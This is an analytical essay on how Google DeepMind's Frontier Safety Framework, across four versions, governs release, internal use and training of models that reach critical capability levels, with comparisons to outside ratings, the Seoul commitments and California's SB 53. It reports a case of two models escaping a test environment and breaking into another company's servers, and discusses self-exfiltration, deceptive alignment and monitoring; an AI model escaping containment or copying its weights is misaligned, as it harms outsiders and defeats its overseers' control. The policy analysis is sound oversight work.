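Once a model sets off an alert, Google could stop four activities: releasing the model to the public, releasing it to a limited group outside the company, using it internally, and training it further. Each carries its own risks. Anyone can try to misuse a public model. Outsiders can misuse a model in training only if they steal it, though the model might cause harm by itself if it has tools during training or testing. Google DeepMind has written different rules for the four activities, and most of the rules have changed between versions of the framework.

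| Activity | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Aim: no deployment at a CCL without appropriate safeguards | General availability only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate | Only after the governance function finds the safety case adequate | Only after the governance function accepts the remaining risk |
| Limited external release | Same aim | No approval rule | Same rule as for public release | Same rule, but Google may skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases |
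| Internal use | Monitoring or tight restriction, as illustrations, at the two highest deployment levels | Monitoring of the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses, at the first deceptive alignment CCL | At ML R&D CCLs, large-scale use needs approval | At ML R&D and misalignment levels, high-risk use needs approval |
| Further training | Aim: no model reaches a CCL without appropriate security | The response plan "may" include a hold | Security counts towards acceptable risk | As in 3.0 |

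### Approval before release

The framework's strictest rule is about release. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that external deployments "take place only after" the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a CCL, the function also needs a safety case.

For the cyber CCL, staff might argue that the safeguarded model refuses requests for help with attacks, and that red teams seldom bypassed these refusals. They could also consider whether someone might disable the safeguards later, how far the model's abilities might improve after the assessment, how many people would have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The governance function then decides whether the release would unacceptably raise the likelihood of harm.

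The rule grew out of the second-highest deployment level in version 1.0. At that level, Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a robustness target, meant to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. It would deploy the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target. Since version 2.0, the rule has made a governance body responsible for deciding whether the safety case is adequate, but it no longer sets a numerical target for the safeguards.

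Version 1.0 also had a higher level, for cases where Google needed to be highly confident that nobody could access the capability. It described the technical means of achieving this as an open research problem. In a footnote to version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case process "extends naturally" to risks that need this level. That is true only if, for these risks, the governance body rejects any safety case that leaves a real chance of access, and the text does not require this.

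Version 2.0 applied the rule only to "general availability", which meant public deployment for production use, without significant restrictions on users or uses. If Google had put a model at the cyber CCL online as an experimental preview, open to anyone with an account, it could have argued that the preview was not meant for production use and needed no approval. Attackers could have used the preview as easily as a generally available model. A release to a few hundred selected companies would have fallen outside the rule.

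Version 3.0 closed this gap by extending the rule to "external deployments". Google DeepMind did not define the term there, but in ordinary usage it includes giving a model to a single outside tester. This makes the rule circular, because a good safety case may need evidence from outside red teams, who cannot be given the model until a safety case is approved. Google could avoid this problem by writing a narrower safety case for the testers, because the scope of a deployment is one factor staff may weigh.

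A footnote in version 3.1 lets Google skip the critical capability assessment, the full check of a model against each level, for low-risk releases. The governance function must still find the risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a TCL or CCL. The most sensible reading is that, because nobody has fully tested the model, reviewers should consider whether the release would be safe if the model did have the dangerous capability.

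The footnote gives a small number of trusted testers as its example, but the glossary defines these deployments more loosely as "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations", and doesn't mention trust or set a maximum number of users. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but one capable attacker might be enough to cause severe harm. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google now stages some releases and at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, so the exception could matter in practice.

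The "only after" rule applies to the start of a deployment. If monitoring later changes the safety case materially, staff submit the revised safety case to the governance function. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 of the framework commits Google to withdrawing the model during that review.

### Use inside Google

Google DeepMind took longer to write a firm rule for internal use than for release. The deployment levels in version 1.0 included automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments and, at the top level, "highly restricted and monitored internal use", but the company had not yet assigned these levels to CCLs. Version 2.0 removed the deployment levels and treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, so the approval rule for models at the ML R&D CCLs applied only to general availability.

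Version 3.0 extended the approval rule to large-scale internal deployment of models at an ML R&D CCL. When it announced the change, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that such deployments can also pose risk. A model that can do AI research may be most dangerous when used by a company with the computing power to run it at scale, so a rule that covers only release to customers is poorly suited to this risk.

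Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones. The glossary defines these by what staff use the model for, and gives building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples. This is a better test because five researchers who let a model run experiments unattended could create more danger than 10,000 employees who use it to summarise email. Version 3.1 also applies the approval rule at and above the stealth and situational awareness TCL.

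However, the rule is hard to apply to the ML R&D acceleration CCL. A model reaches this CCL only when it "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, and by then Google has deployed it in the way that needs approval. Read strictly, the rule would require Google to stop that use until the governance function accepted the risk, but the text has no procedure for stopping a deployment already under way. The stealth TCL may reduce the problem, because a model that useful for research would probably have reached that TCL first.

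The timing of tests leaves another gap. Version 3.1 requires a critical capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but not before its first internal one. Staff may assess the model earlier "as appropriate", but if they don't, it could write research code at Google for months before anyone had to check whether that work needed approval.

For the misuse CCLs, which cover CBRN, cyber and manipulation, Google DeepMind does not require deployment safeguards for internal use. Version 3.1 explains that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address insider misuse. This is a little hard to reconcile with Security Level 2+, which the company introduced in the same version partly because of insider threats, and which includes background checks on staff with sensitive access among its *additional* measures. The company may be distinguishing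 employees who misuse the model from employees who steal its weights, but an employee willing to do one may well be willing to do both.

### What the risk acceptance criteria require

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set out when Google will deem a model's risk acceptable. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached no CCL (or, in version 3.1, no TCL either), the risk is acceptable for both deployment and further development. For a model that has reached a CCL, there are two conditions:

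- **Deployment mitigations** have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For the misuse CCLs, this is required "only for external deployment, not further development". For the ML R&D CCLs, it is also required for large-scale internal deployment in version 3.0 and for high-risk internal deployment in version 3.1.
- **Security mitigations** have reached the recommended level, or Google judges that the existing security is adequate. This condition has no exemption for further development.

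The conditions are different for the stealth TCL. Google can meet the condition on deployment mitigations by judging that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The framework recommends no security level for this TCL, so security depends entirely on Google's judgment.

Only security is therefore relevant to training, which makes sense because thieves can steal a model's weights before its release. In the ML R&D domain, Google DeepMind adds that security mitigations protect against a model exfiltrating itself, meaning copying its own weights out of the company's control.

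Suppose a model has reached the cyber CCL and its weights are protected at Security Level 2. That meets the recommendation in version 3.0 but falls short of the Level 2+ recommended in version 3.1. Google could add the missing measures, or it could judge the current security adequate, for instance because it matches that of comparable models or because the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The benefits of open release would be an odd reason to continue training a model whose weights Google meant to keep private.

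The criteria also do not specify who makes this judgment for a model in training. The governance function has to decide before an external release, but for further development the text says only "we assess". The text also sets no date for the judgment. Google has to make the full assessment before the first external deployment, but most of the training may be over by then. The testing schedule in version 1.0 would have produced results during training.

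### Whether a duty to stop training follows

"Only after" makes approval a necessary condition for release. "Acceptable if" states a sufficient condition. When it is met, the risk counts as acceptable, but when it is not met, the risk is not necessarily unacceptable. Similarly, a university that promises a place to everyone with three A grades may still admit others. Version 3.0 makes this explicit with the wording "if, for example".

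But Google DeepMind also writes in the criteria that the condition on deployment mitigations "is required" for some activities and not for others, and a merely sufficient condition is not required for anything. This suggests that both conditions are requirements, and that Google DeepMind waives the deployment condition for further development but not the security condition. This reading conflicts with "for example" in version 3.0, since an example cannot be a requirement, but it is fairly strong for version 3.1.

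On this reading, a duty to stop training would follow from three premises:

1. A model at a CCL poses an acceptable risk for further development only if its security is at the recommended level or Google judges it adequate.
2. This model's security is below the recommended level, and Google judges it inadequate.
3. Google does not continue developing a model unless it has found the risk acceptable.

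Version 3.1 supports premise 1. Whether premise 2 is true depends on the case, but Google has some control over this, because a finding that the security is adequate makes the premise false. Neither version contains premise 3, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Two passages come close to requiring Google to hold back development when security is inadequate. According to the glossary in version 3.1, remaining risk "should be brought within the acceptable levels". That supports a duty to fix the security, but Google could continue training in the meantime. The overviews of versions 3.0 and 3.1 also describe mitigation plans as meant "to ensure severe risks are adequately mitigated when such capability levels are attained". Read literally, this is close to version 1.0's aim of having security ready before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). If the security were late,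 Google could meet that aim only by pausing training. But the sentence describes such frameworks in general, and version 3.1 elsewhere lets staff choose the specific mitigations after a model has reached the level.

Readers of version 3.1 can reasonably expect Google to stop training a model whose security it considers inadequate, but that version does not commit Google to doing so. The aim stated in version 1.0 would have supported a duty to stop, while the word "may" in version 2.0 does not.

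### Three cases under four versions

The table below applies these rules to three models that have each reached a CCL. "Waits" means the text bars the activity until Google meets a condition, and "may continue" means the text does not bar it. The third row uses the CCL for automating AI research and covers only internal use and training.

| Case | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
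|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CCL; safeguards unready, security adequate | Release waits; training may continue | General release waits; limited release, internal use and training may continue unless the plan stops them | External release waits; internal use and training may continue | As in 3.0, but a low-risk release can get approval without a full capability assessment |
| Cyber CCL; safeguards ready, security below the recommended level | Google has missed its security aim, which implies a stop to training | The plan may put training on hold but need not; general release needs an approved safety case | Training meets the criteria if Google judges the security adequate; if not, there is no stated duty to stop | As in 3.0 for training; release waits unless the governance function accepts the remaining risk |
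| ML research CCL; internal safeguards unready, security adequate | Internal use waits if "deployed" includes it; training may continue | Internal use and training may continue unless the plan stops them | Large-scale internal use waits; other internal use and training may continue | High-risk internal use waits, whatever its scale; other internal use and training may continue |

No version of the framework requires Google to stop training a model because safeguards against misuse aren't ready. Release has to wait instead, and this has applied to more releases since version 2.0. A limited release might still be approved under version 3.0 or 3.1 if the safety case relied on tight control of who had access.

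The versions differ most on the second case. Version 1.0 didn't recommend a security level for each CCL, so its column assumes that security is below what Google would have considered appropriate. Version 3.1 gives security more weight in the decision to release. The governance function now decides whether to accept the remaining risk, using criteria that include security, whereas under version 3.0 it ruled on a safety case that dealt mainly with deployment safeguards.

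The third case is harder than it appears in the table, because a model that automates AI research can take part in its own development. Suppose a Gemini model designs and runs the experiments that improve its next version. Google is then both developing the model and using it internally for a high-risk purpose. The exemption for further development should not cover this use, because the glossary gives automating ML R&D as its example of a high-risk internal deployment, and such a deployment takes place "only after" approval. Without approval, Google's researchers could continue the training themselves but could not hand the work to the model. If they had come to depend on it, development would slow considerably. This is the closest version 3.1 comes to a firm limit on development, although it restricts only one way of doing the work.

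### Whether training should continue

The best argument for letting training continue is that developing many safeguards requires work on the model itself. Safety post-training, a deployment mitigation that the framework names, is further training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Red teams need the resulting model to test those refusals, and staff have to fit jailbreak detection to the attacks that work on it. If Google froze all work on a model at the cyber CCL, it would also stop the work that could make the model safe to release. If the weights are secure and no outsider has access, a freeze would do little to prevent misuse in the meantime.

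This argument justifies training that adds safeguards, but not training that makes the model better at cyberattacks while the safeguards are still missing. Google could pause the capability training and continue the safety training, although some training runs do both. None of the four versions makes this distinction. They refer only to "development" or "further development", so a hold worded that way could also stop safety training, and an exemption could also allow capability training.

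The risk of theft is the strongest argument against continuing development, because thieves can remove even good safeguards and further capability training makes a stolen model more useful. Even the recommended security leaves some of this risk. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced state actors might want a model at the cyber CCL, but the additional measures in Level 2+ address insiders and non-state groups. The company argues that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It is much more worried about a model that can automate AI research, and thinks unrestricted access to one "could be catastrophic" without an effective defence.

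Engineers need the model to build safeguards such as refusal training, but measures against theft, such as checking staff backgrounds and restricting access to the weights, do not require further training. Google DeepMind therefore has a good reason to exempt further development from the condition on deployment mitigations but not from the one on security. However, the framework is weak because it attaches no consequence to failing the security condition.

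Misuse by insiders is a smaller but real concern. Before safety training, a model may help with requests that the released version would refuse, so an employee with access could get more dangerous help from it than any customer could. Google believes its baseline controls are enough to deal with this, and they may be, but the framework does not give its evidence.

A model could also escape control before release. The Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them still unreleased, had left a closed environment during cybersecurity testing and broken into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before it is publicly released and without anyone stealing its weights. But it is one case at another company, and better containment might have prevented it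 without a pause in training.

If Google treated such a test as part of further development, its acceptance criteria would require adequate security for the weights but no deployment mitigations. Protecting the weights does not stop an agent from attacking somebody else's servers. Monitoring the agent and limiting its tools might, but the framework classes those measures as deployment mitigations and exempts further development from them, even at the ML R&D CCLs. This is the hardest part of the exemption to defend, because staff can apply such controls during training and testing.

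## How much discretion the wording leaves

Discretion here means the range of choices Google could make about a flagged model without breaching the framework. A word like "may" explicitly gives Google a choice. Words like "acceptable" and "adequate" give it discretion less directly, because they set conditions and Google decides whether a model meets them.

A rule that depends on Google's own assessment still constrains Google, because Google breaches it by skipping the assessment or by reporting a conclusion it doesn't believe. Anyone with access to the files could fairly easily prove that an assessment was missing, but it would be much harder to prove that one was insincere.

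Between an alert and a release, Google has to judge whether the model has reached a threshold, whether the mitigations suffice, which response to choose, how long that response lasts, and whether to amend the framework. The earlier Gemini example can illustrate all five judgments. The model crosses the cyber alert threshold in March, and its security work is due in June. Suppose also that in April a rival releases a model about as good at cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards.

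### One model, five judgments

Whether the model has reached the CCL matters most, because most of the later rules depend on it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind set one cyber CCL at a reduction of "an order of magnitude or more" in the cost of high-impact attacks. If an attack takes $1 million of expert work without the model and $80,000 with it, anyone who accepts those figures would have to agree that the model has reached the level.

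Version 3.1 has no such number. Google DeepMind instead asks whether the model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose the model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The added expected harm is 0.5 percent of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model may well be at the CCL. If it describes the expected harm, Google could answer that $50 million is not severe. The text doesn't define "severe" and supports either reading. frontierrisk made a similar complaint about the CBRN levels, where only the words "significant" and "severe" separate the lower level from the higher one.

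Under version 3.1, if Google finds that the model has reached no level, that settles the question of risk, but under version 2.0 the response plan could still include a hold. In both versions Google "will" assess how close a flagged model is to the CCL, so it cannot ignore the alert.

Suppose Google finds in May that the model has reached the CCL. Google must then decide whether the mitigations suffice, but neither version of the framework sets a measurable standard for this. If red teams get past the safeguards in 3 percent of attempts, reviewers could accept or reject that figure. Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI and found none with a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

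Google must also choose a response. Version 2.0 left a hold on development optional but required a governance body to approve the response plan. Version 3.1 does not require that approval, but it does rule out moving the alert threshold in May, because the example model is no longer distant from the CCL by then.

How long the response lasts also depends on Google's judgment. A hold under version 2.0 might end in June if Google then considered its mitigations adequate. Under version 3.1, the wait for approval to release could end because staff improve the safeguards, because Google plans a smaller release, or because reviewers give weight to the rival's April release. In the last case, Google would have done nothing to make its own model safer.

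Finally, Google can change the text, and in both versions it expects the framework to evolve substantially. Version 3.1 provides for a review at least once a year, with the updated version going to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". It sets no notice period and gives outsiders no role in approving changes. It also does not require a model that sets off an alert to be handled under the version in force at the time. Google published four versions in 23 months, so a model could easily set off an alert under one version and be released under the next.

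| Judgment | What version 2.0 forbids | What version 3.1 forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a threshold? | Leaving a flagged model unassessed | The same, and a new frontier model's first external release without a full assessment, unless the release is low-risk |
| Do the mitigations suffice? | General availability at a CCL before a governance body approves the safety case | External release at a CCL or TCL before the governance function accepts the remaining risk |
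| Which response? | A response plan without approval from a governance body | Moving the alert threshold in response to a model close to the CCL |
| How long does it last? | Nothing, once Google judges that it can apply adequate mitigations | Nothing, once the governance function accepts the remaining risk |
| Should the framework change? | Nothing | Updating the framework without internal review |

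Nearly every entry in the table concerns a step that Google must take. Neither version 2.0 nor version 3.1 specifies a test result that forbids a release no matter what the reviewers conclude. Google could release the example model in May, in June or never, and keep training it throughout, without breaching either version.

### The marginal-risk ground

Version 3.1 lets Google consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other developers' available models already pose, by comparing its model with others in three places. When reviewers assess safeguards against misuse, they may consider whether another company's public model is at the same capability level with less effective safeguards. Google may judge the security of a model's weights adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. It may also lower the recommended security level if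 its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

The last of these grounds for lower security was narrower in version 2.0, where Google DeepMind gave the example of a model no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.1, the comparison models no longer need that record and only have to be less secure. The reason for lower security has therefore changed from the capability seeming harmless to the view that strong security would achieve little.

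For the April release in the example, the argument goes like this:

1. The rival's public model can give attackers about as much help as Google's.
2. Its safeguards are weaker, so attackers can already get that help.
3. Google's release would therefore add little risk.
4. A release that adds little risk is acceptable.

Premise 1 is hard to establish. A CCL is a minimum, so two models can both exceed it and still differ greatly. Google can test its own model with the safeguards off, but it can usually test a rival's model only as a customer would.

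Premise 2 can stop being true. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June. A developer that had justified its own release by pointing to Fable 5 would then have lost that justification. If Google had been that developer, version 3.1 would not have committed it to withdrawing its model.

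Whether step 3 follows depends on what Google does with its own safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting a dangerous piece of help from the rival's model and a 10 percent chance of getting it from Google's, and that the two chances are independent. With only the rival's model available, the attacker succeeds half the time. With both, the chance is 55 percent, so Google has added 5 points. But if Google relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the chance with both models rises to 75 percent, and Google has added 25 points. (If the same jailbreaks work on both models, Google adds less in either case.)

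So the argument gives some support to releasing a model with strong safeguards alongside one with weak safeguards, but little support to weakening the stronger safeguards. One passage of version 3.1 is consistent with this, because its example assumes that the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google's. The summary of the acceptance criteria omits that assumption and refers only to whether other models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations".

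The argument works less well for security. A rival company's badly guarded weights don't help attackers until someone steals them, and if Google guards its own weights just as badly, thieves have two targets instead of one. The security criterion also doesn't require the comparison model to be public or to belong to another company. Read literally, it would let Google justify a new model's security by pointing to one of its own older models.

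Premise 4 does not account for risk accumulating across developers. If the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1 percent and ten developers each add 0.2 percentage points, the chance triples to 3 percent, even though no single release adds much.

#### When every developer reasons this way

For releases, reviewers may compare Google's model only with public ones, so the first company to release a model at a given level cannot use this argument and must justify the release in some other way. Once one careless company has released such a model, though, all the others can cite it, and safeguards across the industry may weaken towards the lowest standard in use. Stelling and colleagues warn of such a collective weakening. They found marginal-risk clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents too, and Meta's condition for stopping development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

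The security criterion doesn't have this limit, because unreleased models can count. Two companies with equally poor security could each cite the other, and neither would have to improve.

Google DeepMind also writes that some mitigations protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is partly right. One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than all of them acting together, but it still reduces it. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. That falls to 35 percent if Google alone cuts its own risk to 1 percent, and to 5 percent if all five do.

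With the same figures, Google's effort is worth more once the other four have made theirs. If they had already cut their risk to 1 percent each and Google had not, the total would be 14 percent, and Google could bring it down to 5 percent by joining them. That is a good reason for Google to promise to adopt a security level once certain rivals do. Version 3.1 contains no such promise, even for security level 4.

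The companies' recent support for a pause has the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each would act only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

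### The critics' argument

Critics argue that a promise is informative only if it rules something out. If Google's text allows it to release, delay or abandon a dangerous model, outsiders cannot use the text to predict what Google will do or to show afterwards that Google broke its promise.

In 2024, critics of version 1.0 wanted Google DeepMind to mark clearly which sentences were plans and which were promises. In that version, the company stated several aims but never used the word "commit". The critics did not object to a company describing tentative plans, which can be useful.

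Stelling and colleagues found that most companies in the industry use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They think the current documents may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

The objection is largely right about outcomes, but the text does rule some things out. Releasing the example model without approval would breach version 3.1. An employee could report the breach, and anyone able to demand the safety case could discover that it did not exist. Outsiders can also compare the published list of considerations with Google's safety reports.

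But these checks depend on access that most outsiders don't have. frontierrisk found that version 3.1 still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Google (2026) says the Launch Review forum approves model releases. The forum can presumably also refuse them, but that leaves open whether executives could overrule it.

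### Outside ratings

Stelling and colleagues come closest to grading the hold itself. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is a policy of putting development on hold when a company cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent on it, and the other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25 percent or less.

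METR checked whether developers had conditions for halting development, and counted Google DeepMind among those that did. Stelling and colleagues also considered how clear and binding the conditions were, but a developer could score 50 percent without making a firm promise. xAI earned that score by stating that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The version 2.0 sentence that Google later deleted was similarly hedged. Stelling and colleagues quote passages from version 3.0, which no longer had it.

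Google DeepMind scored above the median company on risk analysis (21 percent against 17) and on risk treatment, or mitigation (27 percent against 21). It also had the highest score, 50 percent, for explaining why its security levels suit the threats they address. But it scored 12 percent on governance, against a median of 20, and only Magic and Cohere scored lower. Governance covers decision-making and oversight, which determine how Google uses its discretion.

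Seven experts graded nine companies for the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. They used evidence available up to 3 June, by which time Google had published version 3.1. Google DeepMind got a C for its safety framework, below OpenAI's C+ and Anthropic's B−. It also got a C overall, but that grade covers matters unrelated to holds, such as watermarking and user privacy.

The institute listed Google DeepMind with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a red line, and advised Google to "reverse the backsliding". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The charge of backsliding is fair for Google's holds on development but less fair for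 release, where the approval rule covers more deployments than it did in 2025.

Restoring the old "may" sentence would probably not have changed Google's position much. Version 2.0 was still current when the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025, and the institute ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind partly because it considered the risk management in OpenAI's framework more robust.

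The academic paper *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria with grades from A to F but does not grade the companies.

These ratings mostly cover what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

### The case for discretion

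One argument for discretion is that the science of risk assessment is immature. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If testers cannot measure danger reliably, a rule that ties a hold to their measurements will sometimes stop a safe model or let a dangerous one proceed. Staff who can weigh all the evidence may make fewer of these mistakes.

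Stelling and colleagues partly agree, and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, so companies working with the same science have already written firmer documents. Such a company would score only 39 percent for risk analysis, where the science matters most, compared with 75 percent for governance. Scientific uncertainty may therefore explain why Google has no numerical limit for acceptable risk, but not why it doesn't identify who can stop a release.

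A second worry is false alarms. Alert thresholds are set to trigger alerts early, so some alerts will concern models that are not close to a CCL. Suppose Google tests 22 model versions, two of which are close. The tests flag both, plus 20 percent of the other 20. An automatic hold would then stop six models, including four that are not close to a CCL. A strict rule could also make testing worse, because staff who know that an alert will stop their project have a reason to set the threshold high.

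This is a good argument against an automatic, indefinite hold, but not against milder rules. Google could promise a short hold while staff ran finer tests, or start the hold when a model reaches the CCL instead of when it triggers an alert. Either rule would give outside testers less reason to avoid raising an alert.

The objection to stopping alone is harder to answer. If Google stops for six months and its rivals do not, it may lose customers and influence, while the public gains little because equally capable models are still on sale. If the rivals are less careful, the pause might even leave one of them in the lead.

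How much a hold by Google alone protects the public depends on the reason for it. A hold on release protects the public less when rivals sell similar models. But whatever other companies do, a hold on training because of poor security keeps Google from creating a more dangerous model that thieves could steal. Moving first can also have some influence on other companies. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company makes a specific commitment, others find it harder to claim that such commitments are impractical.

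Google defends this discretion on grounds of proportionality. In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that a mitigation plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks". Under version 3.1, mitigations should be in proportion to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This principle rules out heavy restrictions for trivial dangers and light ones for catastrophic dangers, whereas a fixed rule could treat both kinds of danger the same way.

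But Google has not published how much expected harm a given benefit could outweigh. Google would earn much of the benefit, while other people would bear most of the harm. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind at 10 percent on describing its risk tolerance, because it had not defined "severe harm". By contrast, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google could publish such a figure and still decide case by case how to stay below it.

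### Does wording govern conduct?

Critics and defenders both assume that the wording affects what a company does. Anthropic's experience only partly supports this, because the company could change one of the industry's clearest pledges when it chose to. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic one of the four highest scores for its commitment to pause training. In its policy, Anthropic described this as "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that the Future of Life Institute calls a "walk-back on pause commitments".

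The pledge still had some effect. Anthropic had written it plainly, so critics could point to the version that weakened it and ask the company to reverse the change. Google's retreat was harder to spot because its original wording was looser and it didn't announce the change.

The firmness of a commitment depends on who applies it as well as on its wording. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, which is firmer than anything in Google's current framework. But OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove.

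Companies also hold models back when no such sentence requires it. Google, for example, initially decided to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal. A government order, not Anthropic's own policy, took Fable 5 out of service in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

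## Promises and laws that bear on the framework

Standing promises and laws could limit Google more predictably than a one-off government order if they remove a choice that version 3.1 leaves open. The most important one is whether to keep training a model whose security Google considers inadequate.

### The Seoul promise

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by sixteen companies, including Google, at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, where mitigations "cannot be applied" to hold the risks under those thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy" the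 model at all.

The word "cannot" makes this promise narrow. In the running example, the security work is three months late, but Google can still finish it. The sentence before the promise covers delays better, because there the companies undertake to set out processes to continue development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

| Term | Seoul commitments | Version 3.1 |
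|---|---|---|
| Strength | "Commit" in the extreme case; otherwise, processes the companies "intend to follow" | Release "only after" approval; no equivalent for training |
| What stops | Development and deployment | External release and high-risk internal use |
| Trigger | Remaining risk would not stay below a threshold | The governance function has not found the remaining risk acceptable |
| Threshold | The point at which a risk becomes intolerable | A capability level, plus an "acceptable" level of risk that Google does not define |
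| Who judges | The company | The company |
| Changes to the approach | Public updates that include the reasons | A review at least once a year and a log of changes |

The argument for a duty to stop training lacked the premise that Google continues developing a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments come close to supplying that premise, but Google still assesses the risk itself, and no outside body can enforce the commitments.

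In the last row of the table, the companies say their approaches "may evolve" but promise to explain such changes publicly. In its first framework after Seoul, Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in the sentence on holds. It later deleted the sentence, and it explained neither change. This is hard to reconcile with the promise, unless the wording on holds was too minor to count as part of the company's approach.

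### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published framework. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Google easily meets the revenue test, and its top Gemini models very probably meet the computing test.

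California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One topic is how the developer reviews mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but none is about stopping development. The law also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

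A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Lawmakers had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Since the law enforces whatever the developer has written, its effect depends on the verb. The table applies a duty of this kind to the four relevant sentences. (The first two are hypothetical, because Google had replaced both versions before the law took effect.)

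| Google's wording | What a duty to comply would require | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0: "would put on hold", or implement additional protocols | One or the other, when safeguards are late | Doing neither |
| Version 2.0: the response plan "may involve" a hold | A response plan, with or without a hold | Having no plan, but never the lack of a hold |
| Version 3.1: releases "take place only after" the risk is found acceptable | A finding before each release | Releasing the model first |
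| Version 3.1: risk is acceptable for further development "if" security is adequate | No stated duty to stop training | Continued training, only if a court read such a duty into the text |

Google could not break the "may involve" sentence by continuing to train, because a duty to follow a rule adds nothing to what the rule forbids. The "only after" wording is binding, so the Attorney General would have a case if Google released the example model in May without a decision from the governance function. But if the function had approved the release on weak evidence, Google would still have followed its procedure.

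The law also makes an insincere finding riskier. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and of the other steps it took under its framework, when it releases a new frontier model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate. Such an employee could therefore report that a safety case did not exist.

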